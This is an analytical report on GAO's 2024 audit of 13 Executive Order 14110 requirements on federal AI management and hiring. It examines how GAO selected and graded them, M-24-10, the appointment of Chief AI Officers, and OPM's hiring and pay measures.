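# GAO's 2024 audit of AI management and staffing requirements under Executive Order 14110 (GAO-24-107332)

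## How GAO chose and graded the 13 requirements

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines how US federal offices carried out part of Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending and programmes for Congress. It picked 13 of the order's more than 100 requirements, all about managing the government's own use of AI or hiring people who understand the technology. On 9 September 2024, it reported that the responsible offices had "fully implemented" all 13.

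A good deal of that perfect score comes from which requirements the auditors picked and what they accepted as proof.

### The order and the offices with duties under it

The 13 requirements GAO graded were roughly a tenth of those in the order. GAO put the total at more than 100, with deadlines from 30 to 540 days after signature. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, a line-by-line tracker from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 150. Only one of the order's eight principles concerned the federal government's own use of AI; the others covered AI safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and American leadership abroad.

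GAO took the 13 requirements from three sections of the executive order, whose full text is in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. Five come from section 10.1, on management, which sets out who writes the rules for agencies' use of AI and by when. Seven come from section 10.2, on staffing, which launched the administration's "surge" in AI talent. One comes from section 12, which created a White House AI Council to coordinate policy across the government.

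Most of this work fell to central offices that steer other agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues binding management guidance from the White House. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets federal hiring and pay rules. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs shared purchasing and technology services, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science. GAO also counted the Executive Office of the President and the U.S. Digital Service, a team of engineers and designers, for a total of six agencies. That count slightly overstates the audit's breadth, since OMB and OSTP are part of the Executive Office and the Digital Service was part of OMB. GAO did not grade big departments that run their own AI systems, such as Veterans Affairs or Homeland Security.

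### Why GAO looked

Title 31 of the U.S. Code lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, start an evaluation like this one without a request from Congress, and GAO cited that authority for this audit. Either house of Congress can also order such an evaluation, and a committee with jurisdiction can request one. GAO addressed the finished report to 20 members of Congress, including several committee leaders.

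GAO began work on the audit in January 2024, weeks after publishing one with much less favorable results. The earlier audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 12 December, examined 18 requirements from a 2020 statute, two earlier executive orders and an OMB memo. It found that OMB was more than two years late with guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI, and that OPM had fully met one of its four requirements. Of 23 large civilian agencies, ten had met all the requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

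The auditors also reviewed the use-case inventories, which are yearly public lists of agencies' current and planned uses of AI. Twenty agencies had filed inventories, with about 1,200 entries in total, and 15 of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" in the field for a project's stage of development. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

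The earlier audit could not test Executive Order 14110. GAO had drawn its requirements from the rules in force in April 2022 and, as the government technology news site MeriTalk pointed out, the draft was already out when Biden signed the order. The grading scale was almost the same as in 2024, but it produced many bad marks. Central offices also did badly, so some of the later improvement may be real, since Executive Order 14110 was new and set short deadlines. Still, 12 of the 18 older requirements were duties for individual agencies, and the 2024 list has none of that kind.

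### Three tests

GAO narrowed the 100-odd requirements to 13 by keeping those that were due within 150 days, had government-wide implications for AI management and talent, and had a clear deliverable.

Biden set most of these deadlines as a number of days from the date of the order, 30 October 2023. GAO's list gives only the months, so readers have to count the days themselves to check whether an office was late.

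| Days | Deadline | Requirement | Responsible office | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 Nov 2023 | Consider giving AI projects priority for technology funding | Technology Modernization Board (GSA) | 10.1(g) |
| 45 | 14 Dec 2023 | Identify priority areas, key skills and faster hiring routes | OSTP, OMB | 10.2(a) |
| 45 | 14 Dec 2023 | Convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force | White House deputy chief of staff for policy | 10.2(b) |
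| 45 | 14 Dec 2023 | Develop recruitment plans and begin to carry them out | Digital Service, OPM, GSA fellowship programmes | 10.2(c) |
| 60 | 29 Dec 2023 | Convene and chair an interagency AI council | OMB | 10.1(a) |
| 60 | 29 Dec 2023 | Review the need for hiring and workplace flexibility | OPM | 10.2(d)(i) |
| 60 | 29 Dec 2023 | Consider "excepted service" posts, outside normal competitive hiring | OPM | 10.2(d)(ii) |
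| 90 | 28 Jan 2024 | Issue a framework for clearing new cloud technologies faster | GSA | 10.1(f)(ii) |
| 90 | 28 Jan 2024 | Coordinate pooled hiring across agencies | OPM | 10.2(d)(iii) |
| 120 | 27 Feb 2024 | Issue guidance on pay flexibilities | OPM | 10.2(d)(iv) |
| 150 | 28 Mar 2024 | Issue guidance to agencies on the use of AI | OMB | 10.1(b) |
| none | yearly | Issue instructions for use-case inventories | OMB | 10.1(e) |
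| none | none | Establish the White House AI Council | Executive Office of the President | 12(a) |

Seven of the 11 dated deadlines had already passed when the audit began. The table includes every requirement in sections 10 and 12 with a deadline of 150 days or less, so GAO did not favor requirements within that window that agencies had met.

The window excluded several similar requirements with later deadlines. Section 10.2(d) gave OPM nine tasks, and GAO graded the four that were due within 120 days. It did not grade the four due on day 180, 27 April 2024: a policy on skills-based hiring, a working group of recruiters, a review of the qualifications for senior executives and a review of what civil engineers need to know about AI. The ninth task, a look at faster security vetting, had no deadline. The window also excluded OPM's guidance on generative AI at work and GSA's help for agencies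 that buy AI, both due on day 180.

Other duties had deadlines that ran from the date OMB issued its guidance, and these all fell after GAO's cut-off. OMB had 60 days from that date to develop a method for tracking agencies' progress and 180 days to bring AI contracts into line with the guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 90 days to develop tools for managing risk.

The last two rows of the table do not really fit the first test, because GAO listed their due dates as "N/A". The White House AI Council is also an odd requirement to grade, because section 12 of the order created it as soon as Biden signed. GAO did not explain why it included these two undated items and not others. The order also required the Chief Data Officer Council, with no deadline, to write a library of job descriptions for data scientists and a hiring guide, but GAO left out both of these concrete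 deliverables.

The second test, government-wide effect, led GAO towards requirements for central bodies such as OMB rather than for individual agencies. The order required every agency head to offer AI training, and agencies to use all appropriate hiring powers to recruit AI specialists quickly. To grade duties like these, GAO would have had to go from agency to agency, as it did in 2023. The most important example is the Chief AI Officer, the official in each agency who coordinates its use of AI and manages the risks. Section 10.1(b) required OMB to issue guidance instructing each agency to name one within 60 days. GAO checked that this instruction was in OMB's memo, M-24-10 of 28 March 2024. The 60 days ended on 27 May, before GAO fixed its grades in June, but none of the 13 requirements covered whether individual agencies had complied.

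Requirements with clear deliverables are easy to verify. An office that has issued a pay memo, for example, can quickly prove it. Such requirements also tend to come first in an order, because somebody has to convene the council and write the rules before anyone can follow them. But two of the 13 asked an office only to "consider" something. For the funding board, GAO relied on GSA officials, who said its members had discussed the idea at two meetings in November 2023.

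GAO has chosen requirements differently in other audits. In *Cybersecurity* (2024), an audit of Biden's earlier order on that subject, GAO reviewed all 55 leadership and oversight requirements and found 49 fully complete. That audit also covered central bodies, including OMB, so central offices do leave some requirements incomplete when the list is longer. For a follow-up on AI in September 2025, GAO dropped the 150-day test and chose requirements that were still current.

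### Evidence and grades

Between January and September 2024, GAO collected documents, such as draft guidance on inventory reporting, memoranda and presidential fact sheets, and compared them with the wording of each requirement. It also interviewed officials from all six offices, including OMB's AI policy adviser and GSA's chief data officer. Government auditing standards require enough suitable evidence to give findings a "reasonable basis", and GAO judged that its evidence met this standard.

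Each requirement then got one of three grades:

- **Fully implemented:** the agency "provided evidence that fully satisfied the requirement".
- **Partially implemented:** the evidence "satisfied some, but not all, of the requirement".
- **Not implemented:** the agency "did not provide evidence that satisfied any of the requirement".

GAO's grades reflect whether the evidence an office provided matched the wording of the order. An office that did the work but could show GAO no evidence of it would fail. Issuing a memo that covered what the order listed would be enough to pass, even if nobody read it. The grades don't measure quality, results, or lateness.

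A requirement could be met late and still be graded fully implemented. The framework in the table for clearing new cloud technologies belongs to FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. The framework was due on 28 January 2024, and GSA issued it on 27 June, 151 days late. GAO graded it fully implemented because the grades describe the position "as of June 2024". If GAO had graded the requirements at the end of March, when the last of the dated ones fell due, it could have graded at most 12 of the 13 fully implemented.

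Before publication, GAO sent a draft to the Executive Office of the President, OMB, OPM, OSTP and GSA. The law requires GAO's final reports to state any significant change to a finding that resulted from agency comments, and the reasons for it, and GAO recorded no such change here. OMB and OSTP sent technical comments, which GAO incorporated "as appropriate", and the other three had no comments. In response to the draft of the 2023 audit, 16 agencies had sent letters, and OMB had disputed one of the recommendations. This time GAO graded all 13 requirements as fully implemented, which gave the agencies little reason to dispute the grades, so nobody outside GAO tested them before publication.

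A reader who wants to check a single grade will need several tables. Table 1 summarises the 13 requirements with their due months, and table 10, in the appendix, gives the order's wording at length with subsection numbers. Table 3 lists the grades on one page. Tables 4 to 9 give the evidence for, in order, the Executive Office, OMB, OSTP with OMB, GSA, OPM, and the joint recruitment plans. The text around those six tables often shows whether GAO saw a document or relied on an official's statement.

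### The result and how people took it

Agencies met all 13 requirements, so GAO made no recommendations. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director in charge of the audit, told a conference that week that this was rare for GAO and called the audit "a good news report." According to MeriTalk, Walsh did not find the result surprising and said one would expect the White House to put the "low-hanging fruit" early in the order. A few days earlier, Dave Hinchman, another GAO director, had stressed how short 150 days is for a huge federal agency and doubted that the government had as much AI in use as people think.

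Some press coverage claimed more than GAO did. FedScoop's *Agencies have cleared AI executive order's talent benchmarks, GAO says* (2024) reported that the offices had finished all 13 requirements by the March deadline, but also gave June as the release date of the FedRAMP framework. The mistake is easy to make because GAO's summary puts "due by the end of March 2024" right beside "fully implemented". The title of Government Executive's *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says* is also wrong, because GAO graded 13 selected requirements and section 10 alone contains many more. The article also cites a January White House announcement that agencies had met every 90-day requirement, but the FedRAMP framework was one of those requirements and GSA did not finalise it until June.

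In February, researchers at Stanford HAI (2024) tried to check the January claim by looking for public evidence on the 21 requirements across the whole order that were due by day 90. They could verify 11 as fully implemented and found eight in progress. The two scores are compatible because GAO graded a narrower list some months later and could ask officials for documents that the public had never seen.

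## What GAO found on management, and whether agencies named Chief AI Officers

GAO graded 13 requirements, six of which concerned management rather than hiring. The evidence for some of those six grades is much stronger than for others.

| Requirement | Responsible office | Due | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the White House AI Council | Executive Office of the President | No date | The order created the council on 30 Oct 2023 | Fully implemented |
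| Convene an interagency council on agencies' use of AI (the CAIO Council) | OMB | 29 Dec 2023 | OMB held the first meeting on 12 Dec 2023 | Fully implemented |
| Issue guidance to agencies on the use of AI | OMB | 28 Mar 2024 | OMB issued M-24-10 on 28 Mar 2024 | Fully implemented |
| Issue instructions for use-case inventories | OMB | Yearly | OMB issued instructions in early 2023 and a draft update on 28 Mar 2024 | Fully implemented |
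| Issue a framework for giving new technologies priority in FedRAMP security approvals | GSA | 28 Jan 2024 | GSA issued the framework on 27 June 2024 | Fully implemented |
| Consider giving AI projects priority for technology funding | Technology Modernization Board (GSA) | 29 Nov 2023 | The board discussed it at two meetings in Nov 2023, according to GSA officials | Fully implemented |

### How well the grades hold up

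Officials told GAO that the White House AI Council had met every four to six weeks since the order created it, which exceeds the requirement.

OMB convened the other council, the Chief AI Officer Council, 17 days early, and GAO saw the meeting invitation. The order called for the council to include the heads of the CFO Act agencies (the 24 largest federal agencies, listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990), the Director of National Intelligence, and anyone else OMB chose. GAO relied on OMB's statement about membership, and the evidence it cites covers the CFO Act agencies but not the intelligence director, which is a small gap. The council's name is more likely to mislead, because its member agencies did not necessarily have Chief AI Officers (CAIOs). In December 2023 agencies were not yet required to have one, and until they appointed one, the order let them send another official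 of roughly assistant secretary rank.

The Technology Modernization Board helps decide which agencies get money from a central fund for updating government technology. The order told it to consider, "as it deems appropriate", prioritising AI projects for at least a year. GSA officials described oral discussions of the idea, but GAO cites no minutes of them, and a board that briefly discussed the idea and rejected it would also have met the requirement. The fund's programme office later invited proposals for AI projects, in February 2024, which is better evidence that the board took the idea seriously. By June six agencies had applied, but the board had not finished evaluating their proposals.

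The content of GSA's FedRAMP framework closely matches the order. The framework prioritizes generative AI used for chat interfaces, writing and debugging code, and generating images. It also covers the software interfaces that connect these products to other systems. Its weakness is the 151-day delay, which the grade does not reflect.

The use-case grade is the hardest to defend. The order required OMB to issue instructions for the inventories every year and to expand, as appropriate, what agencies report about managing the risks. GAO cited two documents, but OMB issued the first in early 2023, months before Biden signed the order, and the second was only a draft. GAO also wrote that OMB "expects to complete this annual EO requirement" by the end of 2024, even though GAO had graded the requirement as complete.

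By GAO's own definitions, "partially implemented" looks like a better fit than the rating GAO gave. GAO's rating could be defended on the grounds that a yearly duty with no fixed date was not overdue in June, and that agencies did have a set of instructions to work from. But a duty can be unfinished without being overdue, and GAO's scale has no grade for a duty in progress.

GAO's grading of the other five is fairly well supported. Every deliverable existed by June, and GAO disclosed in the report the FedRAMP date, the draft status of the inventory instructions and the officials' account of the board meetings. GAO also did not write the order, and if the White House asked a board only to consider something, failing the board for not doing more would hold it to a requirement that did not exist.

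### M-24-10 and its two grades

OMB's guidance is the most substantial of the six deliverables, and it came out on the day it was due. It is a memo from OMB's director at the time, Shalanda Young (2024), titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* and better known as M-24-10. The order required the guidance to specify nine things.

| | What the order asked for | What M-24-10 contains |
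|---|---|---|
| 1 | A requirement for each agency to name a CAIO within 60 days | A deadline of 27 May 2024 |
| 2 | The CAIO's role, seniority and reporting lines | 21 listed responsibilities and a minimum rank |
| 3 | AI governance boards at CFO Act agencies | Boards chaired by the deputy secretary, with the CAIO as vice-chair, meeting at least twice a year |
| 4 | Minimum risk practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety | Impact assessments, real-world testing, independent review and monitoring by 1 December 2024, or the agency must stop using the system |
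| 5 | Uses presumed to affect rights or safety | A list in an appendix |
| 6 | Advice on removing barriers to responsible use | Recommendations on computing, data, cybersecurity and staff |
| 7 | AI strategies at CFO Act agencies | Public strategies within a year |
| 8 | Advice on testing, labelling and buying AI | Recommendations that include managing risk in procurement |
| 9 | Public reporting on compliance | Public compliance plans within 180 days, then every two years until 2036 |

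GAO stated in one sentence that the memo includes the nine requirements and did not publish an item-by-item comparison. Most of the items are easy to find in the memo. The order asked for each only "to the extent appropriate", which gave OMB some latitude. The eighth item takes the most work to check because it has nine parts, including "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and watermarks on AI-generated content.

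GAO also assessed OMB's guidance against the AI in Government Act of 2020 and rated it less favorably. GAO's December 2023 audit had recommended that OMB issue the overdue AI guidance the act required. GAO reported on its web page for that recommendation that, as of May 2024, OMB had met most of the requirement but had not given agencies a template for their compliance plans, which the act also requires. Young had promised templates in M-24-10 but did not attach any.

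The two grades are consistent. The order's nine items do not include a template, so the memo could satisfy the order in full and the statute only in part. But the 2024 report's grade alone will mislead a reader who wants to know whether OMB had done what the law required on AI guidance by mid-2024.

OMB seems to have supplied the template later. Stanford researchers found the same instructions copied word for word into 11 of the plans that agencies published that autumn, and used the shared wording to reconstruct an 18-item template. GAO's page still listed the recommendation as open in April 2026, but the note beside it had not changed since May 2024, so the entry seems out of date. GAO counted four of its 35 recommendations from 2023 as implemented in July 2025, the same number as a year earlier.

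### Did agencies name Chief AI Officers?

The deadline for naming a CAIO, 27 May 2024, fell after GAO's end-of-March cut-off, so the evidence on appointments has to come from elsewhere.

Under M-24-10, a CAIO could exempt a system from the minimum risk practices, or determine that a system presumed to affect rights or safety did not in fact do so. CAIOs had to justify these decisions in writing and report them to OMB. They could not delegate the decisions, so an agency without a CAIO had nobody who could grant a waiver. At CFO Act agencies, the CAIO had to be at the level of the Senior Executive Service, the government's senior managers, or equivalent. At other agencies, the CAIO had to be at least a GS-15, the top grade of the standard federal pay scale.

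OMB gave the first public account of the appointments in the week of the deadline, when a spokesperson, Christina Wilkes, told Axios that all 24 CFO Act agencies had named CAIOs, "as well as dozens of smaller agencies". Some agencies had appointed theirs before the memo. Eric Hysen, the chief information officer at Homeland Security, had been its CAIO since September 2023, before Biden signed the order.

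Agencies had to report their appointments to OMB, so it was in a good position to know. But it was also describing the success of its own policy, and "dozens" leaves unclear how many small agencies had missed the deadline. M-24-10 covered nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulators that the order's definition of an agency had excluded.

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in the Stanford white paper *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, looked for agencies' CAIOs roughly as a member of the public would. They narrowed a standard directory of 286 federal agencies and subagencies to 266. For each one, they checked the agency's AI web page, then the government's AI.gov site, then two search engines, and finally any compliance plan the agency had published. Their data run to 20 October 2024. They also interviewed several CAIOs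 anonymously.

| Group | Number | Publicly named a CAIO | Published a compliance plan or a statement that they use no covered AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFO Act agencies | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Other independent agencies with 1,000 or more staff | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Both groups together | 35 | 33 (94%) | 30 (86%) |
| All agencies and subagencies | 266 | 80 (30%) | 55 (21%) |

The two large agencies with no public CAIO were the Federal Communications Commission and the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs the government's international broadcasters.

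M-24-10 required agencies to give their CAIO's name to OMB, but its instructions on appointing a CAIO did not require them to publish it, so the 30% figure does not mean that 70% of agencies broke the rule. Wang and colleagues think the true rate is probably much higher than the visible one. The White House's own public list included only 69 of the 266 agencies.

The total also counts bureaus inside departments separately, such as the Food and Drug Administration within Health and Human Services. It isn't entirely clear whether M-24-10 required bureaus like that to have their own CAIO. When the researchers counted only parent agencies, 76% had publicly named a CAIO.

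All 24 CFO Act agencies named Chief AI Officers. OMB confirmed this in May, and an independent search had found all 24 names by October. It is a little less certain that all 24 met the deadline. Wang and colleagues write that they did, but a search that ended in October can only show that an appointment was public by then, so the evidence for the May date is mainly OMB's statement. Nine of the 11 other large agencies had certainly made an appointment, and the remaining two may have reported one to OMB privately. The public record is not enough to determine whether the small agencies did.

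### Officials with two jobs

Of the 80 CAIOs Wang and colleagues could identify, 71 (89%) held another post at the same time. At least 23 were also chief information officers and 12 were chief data officers. At the Federal Trade Commission, one person held all three titles.

M-24-10 expressly allowed agencies to give the role to an existing official, provided that person had "significant expertise in AI". At CFO Act agencies, AI specifically, rather than data or IT in general, also had to be a primary part of the official's job. Hysen told Axios that AI took up more than half his working time, which seems to meet the second condition. Nobody has published a similar figure for all the others.

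Expertise is harder to judge from a public biography, but the researchers' findings are not very reassuring. Of the 80 CAIOs, 45 had identifiable technology experience outside government, and only a minority of those had worked specifically on AI. Three had doctorates in computer science. Only the Justice Department had chosen a CAIO from outside government, Jonathan Mayer, a professor of computer science and public affairs. One CAIO told the researchers that the CAIO Council had too little knowledge of AI.

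The CAIOs disagreed about whether holding two jobs was a problem. Some said that a small agency does not have enough AI work to fill a full-time post, and that an insider already knows the systems and the people. Agencies also had only 60 days and no new money, so promoting from within was the quick option. CAIOs at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated official, because inquiries from Congress, oversight bodies and the press can take up the time of someone who is already running the IT department. Both views are plausible, and they suggest that the 89% figure matters mostly at the big departments. OMB kept the requirement to have a CAIO in the memo that replaced M-24-10 in April 2025.

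### Compliance plans and governance boards

The compliance plans were due on 24 September 2024, 15 days after GAO published its report. Wang and colleagues found that 55 agencies had posted responses by 20 October, 42 with plans and 13 with declarations that they did not use, or expect to use, the kinds of AI that M-24-10 covers. All 24 CFO Act agencies had posted plans, five of them some weeks late. Only six of the 11 other large agencies had posted a response, three of them on time.

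Agencies had to publish their plans but not their CAIOs' names, so a missing plan is better evidence of a missed requirement than a missing name. An agency without its own plan may still have complied, because 173 smaller agencies and bureaus relied on a parent department's plan.

These results are still far better than those under a 2019 executive order on AI, when only five of 40 agencies published the plans they owed. The researchers did not try to prove why compliance improved, but they mention two possible reasons, growing public attention to AI and OMB's decision to appoint an AI director.

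All 24 CFO Act agencies reported in their plans that they had a governance board, which they had to convene by the same May deadline as the CAIO appointments. The plans are the agencies' own accounts, and many lacked detail on what the boards would do. Of the 42 agencies with plans, 32 described what they expected their board to achieve, and 14 explained how it would do so. Twenty-five reported having internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 described specific safeguards.

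Twenty-eight agencies named barriers to using AI responsibly. Several complained of delays in getting cloud services through FedRAMP, the process that GSA's late framework was meant to speed up for AI products. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded". The 2025 budget requests also suggest limited funding. Only 20 agencies asked for staff to support their CAIO, and outside the Defense Department the average request for a CAIO's office was $270,000. The researchers acknowledge that uncertainty about the federal budget may explain some of that restraint.

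Wang and colleagues warned that short deadlines and a heavy focus on risk rules could produce "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules on paper without real leadership on AI. The researchers counted appointments and documents, and said they could not measure whether either improved agencies' use of AI. When the paper came out in January 2025, OMB did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to FedScoop's *Stanford report*.

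## What GAO found on hiring and pay

The other seven requirements GAO evaluated were about recruiting people who understand AI. OPM was solely responsible for four of them and shared responsibility for a fifth.

| Requirement | Responsible office | Due | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force | White House deputy chief of staff for policy | 14 Dec 2023 | The task force first met on 17 Nov 2023 | Fully implemented |
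| Identify priority mission areas, key types of talent and faster hiring routes | OSTP, OMB | 14 Dec 2023 | The offices settled the mission areas by 12 Dec 2023, according to officials | Fully implemented |
| Develop recruitment plans and begin to carry them out | Digital Service, OPM, GSA fellowship programmes | 14 Dec 2023 | A recruitment page, AI.gov/apply, opened in Oct 2023 | Fully implemented |
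| Review the need for hiring and workplace flexibility | OPM | 29 Dec 2023 | OPM granted direct-hire authority on 29 Dec 2023 | Fully implemented |
| Consider excepted service appointments | OPM | 29 Dec 2023 | OPM authorised them in the same memo | Fully implemented |
| Coordinate pooled hiring across agencies | OPM | 28 Jan 2024 | OPM posted a shared data scientist job in Jan 2024 | Fully implemented |
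| Issue guidance on pay flexibilities | OPM | 27 Feb 2024 | OPM issued a memo on 27 Feb 2024 | Fully implemented |

None of the seven requirements was demonstrably late. OPM issued both memos on the day they were due, and the task force met almost four weeks early.

### Direct hire and temporary appointments

Federal agencies normally have to rate and rank applicants before choosing one, a slow step that direct-hire authority lets them skip. In its December 2023 memo, OPM gave all agencies this authority for AI-related posts in four job series, OPM's numbered categories of federal occupations: IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts. The authority covers grades GS-9 to GS-15 and runs until 31 December 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. The order had asked OPM to review every grade but let OPM's director decide what to grant, so OPM did not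 breach the order by leaving out the lowest grades.

About 30% of announcements for AI and related jobs since the order had relied on direct hire, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a progress report to the President dated 26 April. The Department of Homeland Security used it to recruit for its AI Corps, a planned team of 50 technologists.

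The December memo also allowed temporary "excepted service" appointments, which agencies make outside the normal competitive process. These let an agency fill a post quickly and adjust the qualifications for it, provided the work helps carry out the order. OPM did more than the order required, which was only to consider allowing such appointments.

### One job posting for several agencies

In pooled hiring, agencies that need the same kind of employee advertise once, assess the applicants once and share the list of those who pass. Candidates agree to let other agencies see their applications, and an agency with a similar vacancy can hire straight from the list.

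GAO's evidence was a data scientist job that OPM advertised in January 2024 on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. The duties included work on AI, and ten experts from nine hiring agencies had met to identify and assess the skills required. OPM later reported that agencies could hire from 181 qualified data scientists, apparently as a result of this exercise. The figure comes from *Strategic Goal 1*, part of OPM's performance report for the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. OPM also set up shared lists for IT specialists and data management specialists.

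OPM did not publish how many of the 181 got jobs. The best evidence is in OPM's *Agency Priority Goals*, another part of the same performance report. OPM launched 18 pooled hiring actions of all kinds that year, four more than its target, but they produced only 96 hires against a target of 350. Even if all 96 had been data scientists from this list, nearly half the people on it would not have been hired through pooled actions by the end of the year, and the true share was probably much larger. None of this lowered OPM's grade, because the order required it only to coordinate a pooled action.

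### What agencies could pay

In OPM's February 2024 memo, *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs*, then-director Kiran Ahuja (2024) summarised what agencies could already offer. The order asked only for guidance on existing tools, and the memo did not create any new pay.

| Tool | Limit at the time | Needs OPM's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment incentive, for new staff in posts that are difficult to fill | 25% of basic pay for each year the person agrees to serve, up to four years | No |
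| Relocation incentive, for current staff who must move to such a post | Same | No |
| Retention incentive, for valuable staff who are likely to leave | 25% of basic pay, or 10% when paid to a group | No |
| Student loan repayment | $10,000 a year and $60,000 in total | No |
| Higher starting salary | Step 10, the top of the person's grade | No |
| Waiver of the usual incentive limits | 50% | Yes |
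| Critical position pay, for posts that need extremely rare expertise | Level I of the Executive Schedule, the pay level of cabinet secretaries | Yes, in consultation with OMB |

A recruit earning $120,000 a year who agrees to stay for four years could receive up to another $120,000 in recruitment incentives. Agencies can also combine the tools, and Ahuja pointed out that if OPM has approved direct hire for a post, an agency can treat it as difficult to fill without further evidence. OPM has since revised its rules under the law that authorises recruitment and relocation incentives, effective 13 February 2026, so anyone applying them now will need the current version.

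The memo met the requirement, but the administration did not think existing pay was enough. The task force acknowledged that government cannot match private salaries for technical jobs. OPM had proposed that Congress raise several of the limits, including those on student loan repayment and critical position pay.

### Where the evidence is thin

GAO documented most of its four grades for OPM well, citing two memos, a job posting and a presentation on the pooled hiring. For the review of hiring needs, however, the order called for an "evidence-based review", and GAO relied on OPM's statement that it had done one. The direct-hire memo shows that OPM reached a decision but little about the evidence behind it.

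GAO relied heavily on OSTP and OMB officials for information on the priority mission areas. The officials said their directors had chosen three: using AI to improve government services, building the capacity to regulate AI, and strengthening AI research. They also said the offices named in the order had approved a more detailed set of categories and activities by 12 December 2023, two days before the deadline. GAO verified the specific activities itself, but not until July 2024, which is odd because its grade describes the position "as of June".

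The same requirement also covered types of talent. OSTP gave GAO examples of the skills it wanted, such as testing and auditing AI models. GAO took its fuller list of roles from the task force's April report, which came four months after the deadline. The work clearly existed by the summer, but whether all of it existed in December depends on what officials said.

The order required the AI and Tech Talent Task Force to include OPM's director and a representative of the CAIO Council, but neither appears in the membership that OMB described to GAO. The task force's own report lists both OPM and the council, so OMB's description was probably incomplete.

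The recruitment plans have the weakest published evidence of the seven. The order asked the Digital Service, OPM, two GSA fellowship programmes and agencies' own talent programmes to develop plans and start carrying them out. GAO does not describe or cite any of these plans. It cites OMB officials' account of the AI.gov/apply page, along with totals for applications and hires. The auditors may have seen plans they did not mention, and hiring through several programmes is hard without some sort of plan, but readers can confirm this grade only by inferring from the results that the plans existed.

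### How many people the government hired

OMB supplied the hiring figures in GAO's report. Its officials said the AI.gov/apply page had directed about 2,300 job applications to four talent programmes by February 2024. OMB also reported that agencies had hired over 150 people for "AI and AI-enabling" roles since the order, and that as of April the government was on track to hire 94 more by summer.

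The application figure covers only people who came through that page. The task force reported that two of the programmes, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the U.S. Digital Corps, received over 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in the two weeks after Biden signed the order. Interest was high, but these counts overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

GAO also described the 94 hires slightly wrongly. The task force's report breaks the number down:

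| Programme | Hired by 31 Mar 2024 | Planned for Apr to Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Digital Service | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 |
| U.S. Digital Corps | 0 | 52 |
| Total | 22 | 72 |

Twenty-two of the 94 had already been hired, and 72 were still to come. GAO called all 94 "additional", and FedScoop reported that another 94 were expected. This mistake does not affect the projected total of about 244, because the figure of 150 covered only people agencies had hired directly, outside these programmes.

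"AI-enabling" is a broad label. The surge covered lawyers, economists, product managers and technical recruiters as well as data scientists and software engineers. Agencies reported their own numbers, and the task force did not publish a breakdown by occupation, so readers cannot tell from the total how many recruits could build or test an AI system.

The count kept rising after GAO's cut-off. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) put it at over 200 on 26 July. Its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) put it at over 250 by 30 October, including more than 30 people in the Homeland Security AI Corps. OPM (2024) repeated the figure of 250 on 12 November, which seems to be the last official total before Biden left office in January 2025.

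The final number is close to what the task force had projected for the end of August, so the surge brought in roughly as many people as planned, perhaps a little late. The number still calls for some caution, because the White House also claimed in the October fact sheet that agencies had completed every action due in the first year "on schedule", which was not true of the FedRAMP framework.

### Whether people stayed, and whether there were enough of them

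None of these official counts shows how many recruits stayed. That figure would have been useful even without a change of president, because some of the jobs were short by design. Presidential Innovation Fellows serve for one year, and Digital Corps fellows serve for two before moving into a permanent federal post. In 2025, according to The Independent, a former recruiter for the surge told TIME that only about 10% of roughly 250 hires remained.

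The evidence on whether the government had enough AI staff is better, and it mostly suggests that it did not. According to the task force's April report, agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire over 500 more people by September 2025 and said they currently needed more than 350 others. The task force's first recommendation was that Congress pay for more AI and technology staff.

The task force also surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies. More than half thought their organisation lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI. About half had no access to the data, software or computing power they would need to build or test it, so hiring alone would not have solved the problem. With so few respondents, the percentages are only a rough guide, but they fit with later research. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* used agencies'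 AI inventories from 2023 to 2025 and interviews with federal technologists, and found that limited workforce capacity was still slowing adoption.

### The AI job series OPM still owed

OPM met all four of its requirements under the order but had not finished the work due under an older law, the AI in Government Act of 2020. That law required OPM to create a job series for AI work or update an existing one, estimate how many AI positions each agency had, and forecast those numbers two and five years ahead. In December 2023, GAO recommended that OPM do all three, and OPM partially agreed.

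By May 2024, OPM had produced the estimate and the forecast but had not created or updated a job series. GAO still lists the recommendation as open, although its note on the subject has not changed since that month. The job series recommendation was not among the four that GAO had counted as implemented by August 2024, and that total had not risen by July 2025.

By November 2024, OPM had issued guidance on classifying AI jobs and assessing candidates, along with a list of the skills AI staff need. The achievements it reported that month did not include a new or updated job series. The statute requires a series, and GAO has not accepted anything else as a substitute. The guidance may still serve much of the same practical purpose, since it helps personnel offices write sensible AI job descriptions within existing categories.

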